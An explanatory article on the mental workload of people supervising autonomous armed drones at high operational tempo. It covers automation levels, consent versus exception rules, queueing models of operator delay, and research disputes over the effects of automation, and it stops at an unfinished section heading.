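# Human workload when supervising autonomous systems at high operational tempo

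## Tempo, workload and the supervisor's job

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, includes the workload of operators who supervise autonomous systems. These operators give instructions to machines that steer vehicles or aim weapons, watch the results, approve or veto what the machines propose, and step in when something goes wrong. A high tempo makes this work hard. An operator who comfortably manages several drones on a quiet patrol may fall behind within minutes when targets, threats and faults arrive together.

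The US Air Force faces the problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), drones that fighter pilots are meant to direct while flying their own aircraft. The service has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril, and plans to have at least 500 of the drones by 2032, as Trevithick reported in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026). F-22 pilots are expected to control them first. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter.

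Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, discussed the load on these pilots on 1 December 2026 at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. He said operators in general already face "a massive cognitive load" that overwhelms them in real time. He also warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", referring to the network of drones and sensors still to come. This warning is a forecast, since the drones will not enter service until around the end of the decade. Cropsey wants an interface like a phone's, very complex inside but simple to use, so that a pilot in combat has only a few largely intuitive decisions to make. He also wants pilots to make those decisions faster than the opponent. The two aims can conflict, because a pilot who decides faster has less time to find out what a simple display has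 left out.

In a smaller case, one operator at a ground station supervises four armed drones searching a wide valley for mobile missile launchers. The drones fly themselves, and their software reports vehicles that may be launchers. The operator has to judge those reports, decide on attacks, keep the aircraft out of a no-fly zone and answer headquarters.

### Two meanings of operational tempo

For this operator, operational tempo is the rate at which events that need a response arrive during an engagement. An event may be a possible launcher, a lost data link, a drone low on fuel or a question over the radio. If one event arrives every two minutes, she has time to think about each, but at six a minute she has only ten seconds for each.

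Military staff also use the term for something much slower. In US law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), "OPTEMPO" is the rate at which units take part in all military activities, including contingency operations, exercises and training deployments, while "PERSTEMPO" is the time that service members spend on duty away from home. Garamone (1999), in *Optempo, Perstempo*, explained that the Pentagon first measured operations tempo by the use of equipment: flying hours for aircraft, steaming days for ships and miles for tanks. The statutory one-year threshold for high deployment is 220 days out of the past 365, whereas a drone operator's problems begin and end within minutes. A squadron can therefore deploy constantly and spend most of its shifts watching an empty road, or deploy once in three years and meet a hundred events in its first hour.

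In combat doctrine, the US Army defines tempo relative to the enemy. Its manual FM 1-02.1, quoted in the Five Coat Consulting Group's *Tempo*, describes it as "the relative speed and rhythm of military operations over time". The Marine Corps tactics publication, *MCDP 1-3*, teaches that forces create tempo through their use of speed and time. On this view each side tries to impose a pace on the other, so the drone operator does not control her own event rate. An opponent who sends out ten decoy trucks adds ten events to her queue at little cost.

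Even specialists in command have not settled on how to use the word "tempo". *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from the NATO-linked Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE), reserves "speed" for the sensor and the shooter and "tempo" for the strategic and operational levels of command. Under that convention, the operator's event rate would be called speed, though human factors researchers commonly call it operational tempo.

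### Task load, workload, performance and situation awareness

Task load is the set of external demands on the operator, such as the number of events per minute. Workload is how much of the operator's limited mental capacity it takes to meet those demands. The two often rise together, but task load alone does not determine workload.

Suppose two operators work through the same ten-minute recording with the four drones. Each meets forty events, in the same order and on the same screens, so their task load is identical. One has done the job for three years and recognises most vehicles at a glance. The other qualified last month and has to compare each image with a reference card while remembering the positions of three other drones. Both answer all forty events correctly and equally promptly, so their performance is the same. When an instructor asks them to rate the work afterwards, on a questionnaire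 such as the NASA Task Load Index, the veteran gives a low score and the newcomer a score close to the maximum. If one of the drones had lost its data link in the ninth minute, the veteran would probably have coped, but the newcomer might well have missed it.

Performance can also look sound because the operator has lowered her standard. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which people redirected missiles in flight to new targets under time pressure. They often chose an adequate missile when a better one was available. In another experiment in the review, airplane pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the available cues. A count of decisions made on time would not have shown the drop in quality in either experiment.

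Situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, differs from workload. An operator with a heavy workload may know the area well because she has handled every report herself, while one whose drones do nearly everything may have little to do and be unable to say which of them will run short of fuel first. Low workload is therefore a poor design goal on its own. Chen and colleagues recommend a level of automation that keeps the work challenging but manageable and leaves the operator knowing enough to do the task. They note that under full autonomy, supervision becomes a vigilance task, in which people grow complacent and make errors.

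Cropsey used "cognitive load" to mean what human factors researchers call "mental workload", the demands of doing a job in real time. The person doing the job has usually already learned it, and is working under time pressure with other tasks competing for attention. "Cognitive load" has a narrower technical meaning in research on learning. Following work by the psychologist John Sweller in the 1980s, it refers to the burden on working memory while a student takes in new material. Researchers in that field study how to arrange a lesson or a diagram so that students use less of their memory on the presentation and more on the material. A student's effort may produce lasting knowledge, while effort at the drone console mainly uses up capacity that the operator will need for the next event.

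### Supervisory control

Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe supervisory control as a process in which a person intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer connects to the task itself. The word "intermittently" matters because the machine keeps working between the person's interventions.

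Much of the early thinking came from remote work under the sea. In the late 1970s, a laboratory robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt by following a stored program. The operator placed the arm on the nut and recorded commands to grip it, turn it half a circle and pull. If the arm then met resistance above a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again. The operator could start the whole stored sequence with one button and take back control at any moment by pulling the control stick.

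Thomas Sheridan, who led much of this work, later divided the supervisor's job into five roles, which Chen and colleagues set out in order. With the four drones, the operator plans the search before launch and instructs the drones, giving them routes and rules for what counts as a launcher. She monitors them in flight and intervenes when one drifts towards the no-fly zone. Afterwards she learns from the mission, perhaps that the software mistakes tractors for launchers, and changes the rules for next time. Poor planning and instruction leave more to monitor and correct. A rise in tempo affects monitoring and intervening most, because the operator can do much of her planning before the mission and all of her learning after it, but she must respond immediately when a drone nears the no-fly zone.

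An intervention demands more of the supervisor when she has to take over lower-level control tasks. Cummings and colleagues describe drone control as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. A check on the health of the systems runs alongside. The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since a drone has to stay in the air to complete its mission. Flying by hand in the innermost loop takes so much mental capacity that little remains for navigation or targets, and the paper links lapses in prioritizing these tasks to numerous crashes of the Predator drone. An operator with four aircraft can realistically work only in the outermost loop. If one of the four suddenly needs hand flying, the operator can give almost no attention to the other three.

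### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known way to describe how much a machine does is a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Chen and colleagues adapted their version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The right-hand column below applies each level to an attack by one of the four drones.

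| Level | What the computer does | An attack on a suspected launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Makes all decisions, acts and ignores the human | The drone attacks, and the operator has no means to stop it |
| 9 | Informs the human only if its own rules call for it | The operator hears of the attack only if the software rates it worth a message |
| 8 | Informs the human only on request | The operator learns of the attack if she queries the log |
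| 7 | Acts, then informs the human as necessary | A message appears after the weapon has gone |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The attack goes ahead after 15 seconds unless she cancels it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The drone holds fire until she approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software names the best-placed drone, and she orders the attack |
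| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few options | The software shows two or three suitable drones |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | The software lists every pairing of drone and target |
| 1 | Gives no help | She searches the video and chooses target and drone herself |

A single number can't fully describe a system's automation, because choosing an action is only one part of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguished four stages, modelled on the way people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the valley, a drone that sweeps its camera across a road is acquiring information. Labelling a vehicle "launcher" is analysis, choosing which drone should attack is decision selection, and releasing and guiding the weapon is implementation. A designer can set the level of automation separately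 at each stage. The degree of automation combines the stage that the machine has taken over with the amount of authority it has there.

The difference matters to anyone judging whether human approval means much. Two systems can both be at level 5 for the decision, with the drone waiting for permission to fire. In one, the operator watches the video and identifies the vehicle herself, while in the other she sees only a label and a confidence score. The second system requires less work from her per event, so she can keep up better when events come quickly, but her approval then rests on an analysis she did not make and may have no time to check.

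Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. Researchers dispute whether the model predicts what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should turn from artificial laboratory situations to the problems of real operating environments. The model's levels and stages remain useful for describing what a system does, but using them to forecast an operator's workload requires evidence from the job in question.

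### Management by consent and management by exception

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale but have opposite defaults when the operator doesn't respond. At level 5, management by consent, the machine acts only after she approves, so nothing happens while she is busy with another drone. At level 6, management by exception, the machine acts unless she vetoes in time, so the attack goes ahead if she is busy.

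Airliners use a mild form of management by consent. The Airbus A320 does not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until a pilot enables it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is an example of management by exception. During the Iraq war in 2003, its operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, and the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues see automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it, in these cases, but they also point to confusing, often incorrect displays and poor training.

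Each rule creates a different problem as tempo rises. Under the consent rule, the operator must approve every action, which Cummings and colleagues warn may overload someone supervising several drones. Suppose the four drones send six attack requests a minute. The operator has ten seconds for each, including the time she needs to work out which drone sent it and what it is for, and she may start to approve by reflex. If she instead has 15 seconds to veto each request, an average of one and a half countdowns are running at any moment, and every request she fails to reach in time leads to an attack.

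In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality moved their preference towards exception. These are stated preferences from airline cockpits, and 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point. For armed drones at high tempo, time pressure and workload favour exception, but task criticality does not, since a decision to fire is about as critical as a task can be.

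Extra autonomy might resolve the conflict by taking over enough other work to give the operator time for the decisions that matter. Evidence from calm conditions cannot show whether it does. Cummings and colleagues summarise work with simulated combat drones in which operators under low workload performed well whatever level of decision support they had, and performance fell under high workload. It is still an open question whether more autonomy keeps the supervisor's work within limits when events speed up, and how much it reduces awareness, vigilance and the skill to take over when the machine fails.

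## Describing tempo in numbers

Whether one operator can keep up depends on how often events arrive, how long each takes to handle, how soon she must respond and how closely events cluster. A designer can estimate all four from recordings or a simulation, then calculate how busy the operator will be and how long events will wait.

### Event rate, handling time, deadlines and clustering

The event rate depends on what counts as one event. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) describes a US Navy simulation in which one operator protects an oil platform with unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. When an unknown contact appears, the operator sends a surface vessel towards it and examines the picture once the vessel arrives. If the contact is an enemy, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle to it and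 later orders the attack. One contact can therefore create four tasks at different times, so a designer who counted only contacts could put the event rate at a quarter of the true rate.

Handling time runs from when the operator turns to an event until she has dealt with it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The operators took an average of 81.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 57.6 seconds, from selecting a drone in difficulty to sending it a solution. Handling times also differ greatly between jobs. Estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from two to twelve, and *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) attributes the inconsistency largely to differences in how complex and how long the interactions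 were.

The deadline is how long a request can wait before an answer is too late. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's system, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator cancelled within 30 seconds.

The same event rate can be easy or impossible to handle, depending on how the events cluster. Suppose the four drones in the valley raise ten requests in five minutes, an average of two a minute, and each takes 20 seconds to handle. If the requests come 30 seconds apart, the operator answers each one immediately and has ten seconds to spare. If all ten come together, because the opponent has just sent out ten decoy trucks, she gets to only two within 30 seconds and the last waits three minutes. To measure clustering, an analyst can count the events in successive 30-second windows and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is near zero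 for evenly spaced events, near one for events that arrive independently at random, and higher for events that come in bunches.

Software can sometimes spread events out. *On Multi-UAV Scheduling for Human Operator Target Identification* (Ortiz and Langbort, 2011) presents an algorithm that adjusts the speeds of two drones so that their targets do not need the operator's attention at the same time. In 100 simulated missions, the operator always had the required two seconds to look at each target. A simpler rule for changing speed failed in about a quarter of the same missions. The algorithm guarantees enough time only if the targets on each drone's route are far enough apart, at least 148 metres in this simulation, so an opponent could defeat it by placing decoys close together. No people took part, and the simulation assumed that the operator needs a fixed time per target.

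### Time pressure and utilisation

Time pressure is the time that work requires divided by the time available for it. If a drone operator receives six requests in a minute and each needs 20 seconds, the time pressure is 2, and the operator can answer only half of them properly.

Hendy, Liao and Milgram (1997), in *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load*, proposed that the ratio of the time needed to process the information to the time allowed for the decision determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform. At the time, some researchers explained workload by how long people were busy and others by how intense the work was, and both groups reported success. In the model, a harder decision raises the ratio because it takes longer to process. Hendy and colleagues tested the model against data from a simulated air traffic control task.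 *Operator work load* reports a test of three workload measures on a large interactive computer system. The ratio of time required to time allowed and the operators' own ratings of time stress both proved significant and easy to use.

Utilisation is the event rate multiplied by the handling time. Two requests a minute at 20 seconds each make 40 seconds of work in every minute, or 67%. Cummings and Mitchell measure it during a trial by dividing the time an operator is actively engaged in tasks by the system's operating time, and they count perceiving and thinking as engagement. A log of mouse clicks misses some of that thinking and can make an operator look less busy than she is.

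When an operator finishes all the work that arrives in an hour, her time pressure and utilisation for that hour are equal. If more work arrives than she can do, her measured utilisation stops at 100% while time pressure keeps rising, so utilisation doesn't measure how far behind she is. Hourly utilisation also averages out short peaks. Three requests that arrive together, each needing 20 seconds and all due within 30 seconds, create a time pressure of 2 for that half-minute, even if the rest of the hour is quiet.

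### The 70 to 80% planning limit

Planners often treat 70 or 80% utilisation as the upper limit for an operator. One source of this limit is timeline analysis, in which an engineer lists every task in a mission, estimates how long each one takes and compares the total with the time available. *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload* (Stone, Gulick and Gabriel, 1987) describes how Douglas Aircraft applied the method to its airliners. The engineers divided a flight into segments, such as the 26 seconds between releasing the brakes and reaching the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. They broke the crew's work into steps as small as moving a hand to a switch, and timed these steps in mock-ups and from in-flight video. They then calculated a workload index, which was the time required as a percentage of the time available. The index tended to overstate the load because the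 computer program added up the tasks as if each had to finish before the next began, whereas a pilot can listen while setting a switch.

Stone and colleagues note that no workload scale was universally accepted, and that engineers normally used the index to compare designs. Absolute limits nevertheless became common in timeline analysis. Neerincx (2003), in *Cognitive task load analysis*, writes that such assessments often rest on the "notion" that people should not be occupied for more than 70 to 80% of the time available. He attributes the figure to a 1992 work by Beevis and cites no experiment for it.

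Research on air traffic controllers and missile operators gives better support for a limit of about 70%. Cummings and Mitchell support this limit by citing a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic control by Schmidt, a 1983 book on engineering models by Rouse, and a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. Lee, Kolling and Lewis summarise two of these works in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (2011). Schmidt estimated handling times from simulations and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation increased from 65% to 75%.

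Cummings and Guerlain studied operators who redirected cruise missiles in flight. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operator decided which missile should go to which target. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that one person could control up to twelve missiles. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulator for this job. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the other showed which missiles could still take a new target. Operators also answered text questions, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time. According to Lee and colleagues, Cummings and Guerlain varied the workload and the complexity of the scenarios, and performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study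 by Cummings and others found a similar effect in people who used planning software to control several drones.

Lee and colleagues found no such threshold in their own experiment. Twenty-eight people from a university set the speeds of aircraft entering a simulated sector so that none would collide. They worked in spells of one to four minutes, each following a break of 7.5 to 30 seconds. Measured from the start of the break, utilisation rose during each spell from as little as 33% to 90%. The chance of an error rose linearly with utilisation, from about 28% to about 36%, so going from 70% to 80% utilisation adds little more than one percentage point.

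However, their design left out the main danger of high utilisation, which is that a queue forms, because a new aircraft needing a decision appeared only after the operator had dealt with the last one. Lee and colleagues measured how steady work affects mistakes, while Schmidt analysed delay, which can climb steeply even if the rate of mistakes hardly changes.

Utilisation also leaves out what kind of work fills the time. Neerincx adds the depth of thinking tasks demand and the number of switches between unrelated tasks. On this account, an operator who spends 70% of her time on routine confirmations has a lighter load than one who spends it working out why three drones have left their routes. Neerincx and colleagues saw performance drop substantially in a simulator of a Dutch frigate's control centre when the combined load was high, but he says the exact limits have to be measured in each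 field of work. A forecast of 70% utilisation is therefore a good reason to examine a design more closely, but a design with a lower forecast may still be unsafe.

### A queue with random arrivals

Queueing theory explains why delay grows so quickly as utilisation rises. The simplest model treats the operator as one server who handles requests in the order they arrive. Requests come independently at random, at an average rate λ. Handling times also vary at random, following an exponential distribution with mean s, in which most are short and a few are very long. Then:

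- Utilisation: ρ = λ × s
- Mean wait before handling begins: W = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)
- Share of requests that wait longer than t: ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ) × t ÷ s)

In the second formula, ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) is the average number of requests ahead of a new one, including the one the operator is handling. If the four drones together raise two requests a minute and each request takes 20 seconds to handle, utilisation is 67%. A new request then has an average of two others ahead of it and waits an average of 40 seconds. At 2.8 requests a minute, utilisation is 93%, the average number ahead is fourteen, and the average wait is 280 seconds. The event rate is only 40% higher, but the wait is seven times as long because the operator has just 7% of her time left to work off a backlog.

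| Situation | Requests per minute | Mean handling time | Utilisation | Mean wait | Wait longer than 30 s | Not finished within 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tempo | 2.0 | 20 s | 67% | 40 s | 40% | 61% |
| Higher tempo | 2.8 | 20 s | 93% | 280 s | 84% | 90% |
| Fewer, harder requests | 1.0 | 40 s | 67% | 80 s | 52% | 78% |

The bottom row shows what can happen when designers add autonomy. Suppose the drones' software now settles the easy half of the requests and passes on only the hard ones, which take 40 seconds each. Utilisation stays at 67%, so a designer who looked only at that figure would miss the longer delays. A new request still finds two others ahead of it, but each takes twice as long, so the wait doubles to 80 seconds. The share of requests that wait beyond a 30-second deadline rises from 40 to 52%.

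The last column gives the share that misses the stricter 30-second deadline the operator must meet to veto an attack. This share is e^(−(1 − ρ) × t ÷ s), which is 61% even at normal tempo.

The formulas also show that a general limit of 70% utilisation does little to protect work with short deadlines. At 70% utilisation and 20 seconds per request, about 45% of requests wait longer than 30 seconds. To reduce that share to 10%, the designer has to hold utilisation to about 29%, or fewer than one request a minute. If the requests could wait ten minutes, 70% would be comfortable. The curve does not change abruptly at 70 or 80%, so the right limit depends on the deadline and on how many late answers are tolerable for the mission.

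More regular handling times shorten the wait. For any distribution of handling times, the mean wait is the figure above multiplied by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The exponential distribution has c = 1. If every request took exactly 20 seconds, c would be zero and the wait at normal tempo would fall from 40 to 20 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell's handling times had a c of about 0.7, which would give a wait of about 30 seconds. A checklist or display that prevents the occasional five-minute problem can therefore shorten the wait by more than the reduction in mean handling time alone would.

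### Where the simple queue goes wrong

The formulas give long-run averages, and an engagement may end long before the queue reaches them. A queue that starts empty takes roughly ten minutes to settle at normal tempo, but nearly five hours at 93% utilisation. In a 20-minute engagement, the average wait would be well below 280 seconds.

A small fleet may also limit its own queue. The model has an average of fourteen requests ahead of each new one, which is impossible if four drones each raise one request and then stop until the operator answers. Suppose each drone raises 0.7 requests a minute while working, or 2.8 for all four. The queue formulas for a fixed number of machines then give a utilisation of 66% and a mean wait of only 15 seconds. The operator looks comfortable, but the overload now appears as lost drone time. The drones spend 29% of their time stopped or receiving attention, so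 she answers about two requests a minute, not 2.8. The first model is more accurate if launchers and radio calls keep appearing whether or not a drone is waiting.

People also change how they work as a queue grows. They speed up and simplify, like the operators who settled for an adequate missile when a better one was available. They drop tasks, and some requests expire before anyone looks at them. All of this shortens the queue, but waiting times do not measure the harm to the work, so a trial should record the quality of decisions and the number of abandoned requests along with the delays.

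Operators also do not reliably handle requests in order of priority. In the missile simulator, Cummings repeatedly told 42 Navy participants that redirecting missiles came first and answering text messages last. Many of them still answered every message before turning to an urgent redirection. Those who kept answering messages ten seconds after an alert tended to score lower overall, with a modest correlation of −0.29. Cummings had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory. Time spent on messages still counts towards utilisation, so high utilisation does not mean that the operator is doing the most important work.

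A queue model also assumes that the operator knows about every request. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, so a calculation based only on the queue would have missed most of the delay. The exact figures are uncertain because only three people were tested at each level of automation, but the gap between the two average waits is large.

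Operators also create some of their own events. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes simulated rescue missions in which people sent vehicles into a maze to collect objects and had to get the vehicles out before time ran out. With eight vehicles, people tended to overestimate how much they could finish and sent too many in towards the end. In the last minute they rushed to reroute them, often too late. A model with random arrivals leaves out this clustering of events, which came from the operators' earlier decisions.

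Crandall and Cummings replaced the formulas with a simulation that steps from one event to the next. From recordings of people at work, they estimated how a vehicle's state changes with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator takes to switch between vehicles, and which vehicle the operator chooses next. They built the model from one condition of a study with 64 participants, and it predicted reasonably well how performance would change if the interface were different or the vehicles had more autonomy. This approach requires data from a working prototype, while the simple queue requires only an event rate and a handling time.

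### Operators whose speed depends on recent workload

In another group of queue models, handling time depends on how busy the operator has recently been. This is measured by a score x between 0 and 1, which rises towards 1 while she works and falls towards 0 while she rests. The score follows dx/dt = (b − x) ÷ τ, where b is 1 when she is busy and 0 when she is idle, and τ sets how quickly past work stops counting. Handling time is often a U-shaped function of x, because people may be slow after a long quiet spell as well as after a long rush.

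Suppose τ is five minutes, and a request takes 20 seconds while x is below 0.7, rising steadily to 35 seconds as x approaches 1. If requests arrive evenly, one every 30 seconds, x stays near 0.67 and the operator keeps up indefinitely. Then a burst of requests keeps her busy for 15 minutes. Each request now takes almost 35 seconds, so she keeps falling further behind even after the rate returns to one every 30 seconds, which she could sustain before the burst. She recovers only if someone takes work away or requests arrive less often.

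In this example, an operator who works without a break completes about 1.7 requests a minute, while one who is busy 70% of the time completes 2.1. Some models therefore have the software hold back the next task until x falls below a threshold. This suits imagery that can wait, but not a request that expires in 15 seconds.

How much recent workload slows people down is uncertain. Neerincx writes that a high load over a longer period can carry over and reduce people's remaining capacity. Lee and colleagues found no such effect in trials of up to 20 minutes. Errors did not increase over the trial, and a long spell of work did not make the next one worse, even with breaks of 30 seconds or less. However, their participants did a simple task with no queue building up. For an armed-drone post, a designer would have to measure handling times before, during and after a burst in a realistic simulator,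 then fit τ and the slowing curve to those measurements.

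## What automation takes over and what work it leaves

Automation changes both the number of requests and the time each one takes, which the queue calculations treat as given. It removes some of the operator's tasks, leaves others and adds new ones.

### Tasks that disappear, remain and appear

Suppose operators in the valley once worked each drone by hand, and the drones now do most of the work at all four stages.

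| Stage | Tasks that disappear | Tasks that remain | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Steering the cameras along the roads | Deciding which roads matter most | Checking that each camera covers its road, and noticing a dirty lens or a frozen picture |
| Analysing it | Searching the video for vehicles | Judging doubtful vehicles, using what headquarters knows | Checking labels, dismissing false alarms and looking for launchers the software missed |
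| Choosing an action | Comparing the drones' distance, fuel and weapons | Deciding whether an attack is justified | Checking the recommended drone against facts the software lacks |
| Carrying it out | Flying the approach and guiding the weapon | Calling off the attack if civilians appear | Watching for departures from the plan, and taking back control |

A designer who starts from a list of what operators did before the automation will miss the tasks in the last column. These tasks also grow for different reasons. Checking advice takes more time as the drones make more recommendations. Watching for failures takes time even when nothing fails, and each extra drone adds to that time.

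Operators rarely have to take back control, but doing so is slow. If one drone leaves its planned route, the operator has to notice, find out whether the fault lies in the route planner, the navigation sensor or the data link, and learn the drone's position, fuel and weapon state before she can send a safe command. If she had planned the route herself, she would already know much of this.

### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

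The engineering psychologist Linda Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). It tested the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect because Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares the automation to a tree.

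Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch's team worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them by result, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, Kendall's tau, and averaged it across experiments. Tau is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and near zero if there is no consistent relation.

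| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +.51 | <.001 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +.29 | .042 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

These averages measure how consistently an effect went in one direction, not how large it was. If workload ratings fell significantly at every step, tau would be −1 whether the total drop was five points or fifty. A tau of −.24 therefore doesn't mean automation removed 24% of the workload. If an experiment was too small to detect a real drop, the team scored it as no difference.

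Workload ratings gave the weakest of the five results. They fell with more automation in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose strongly in two. The reported p value of .056 is just above the usual threshold of .05, and it appears to be too low. The paper gives a t value of −1.28 from 12 experiments, which corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11.

The ratings may be mixed because operators rate the whole job, including the new tasks. Software that chooses a drone for an operator saves her from comparing them, but she may spend the time she gains working out why it chose that one. Automation improved performance on a second task in three of the eight experiments, which is some evidence that it frees capacity, but the other five found no effect. The team didn't compare fast work with slow work, so the averages cannot show whether automation helps more or less as tempo rises.

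### Automation that analyses and automation that chooses

Six of the experiments compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that also selected an action. The trade-off was much stronger in these experiments, with an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch's team suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and that they lose this benefit when the machine chooses for them.

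In the valley, software that only labels a vehicle "launcher" leaves the operator to pick the drone, so she has to know where her drones are and what they carry. If the software picks the drone too, she can approve the attack without knowing either. When the software fails, she has to find out both before she can act. The team recommended that, where such failures are a serious concern, people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They rejected the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

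The −.90 makes the evidence for this boundary look stronger than it is. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and Onnasch was a co-author of both. The team also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, when it tried several possible explanations and the others did not hold up. The idea is plausible enough to test in a drone simulator, but two experiments can't establish that it applies to every kind of supervisory control.

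### The dispute over professional crews

Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four that used other participants and found little sign of the trade-off. In the experiment with airline pilots, more automation improved routine performance, the only measure available. The experiment with air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures, including workload. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with military participants, only three at each level of automation, showed no effect on routine performance or situation awareness. In the fourth experiment, military personnel worked on a drone-routing task outside their expertise, and their routine performance got worse with more automation.

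Of the four experiments, only the one with controllers measured rated workload. The meta-analysis therefore provides very little evidence about whether automation lightens the work of professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed simulator studies from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes two experiments on software that helps operators follow written procedures. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the software.

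Licensed crews took part in the second experiment, which compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

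Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, because the failure was a valve that did not close while the procedure software kept working. In the valley, the equivalent would be a drone's engine failing while the route planner still gives good advice, which might well help the operator deal with the engine. The lumberjack effect concerns what she does when the planner itself is wrong or stops working, so a designer needs to test both kinds of failure.

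They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which crews reported how important certain plant readings were, not what the readings were at the time. A drone operator can know that fuel matters without knowing that the third drone has ten minutes left. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and its eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference after failures.

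The crews' ratings fitted the lumberjack model better than their measured performance did. With more automation, crews reported poorer cooperation with the software and more difficulties from being out of the loop, or losing touch with what the system was doing. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Crews can misjudge their performance, but an experienced crew may notice that it is losing touch before this causes a measurable error.

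In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their reanalysis of an older Halden study also suggests that the degree of automation may be hard to establish in real work. Experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this from the number and duration of automatic actions, different calculations gave different answers, and they could justify almost any classification. A drone with an autopilot, a route planner and a collision-avoidance system, each active at different times, would be hard to classify for the same reason.

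Wickens and colleagues' objections weaken the claim that professionals escape the trade-off, but evidence that automation reduces professionals' workload is still missing. A designer of a drone post should therefore measure any reduction with trained crews before relying on it to assign them more drones.

### Whether monitoring is itself a load

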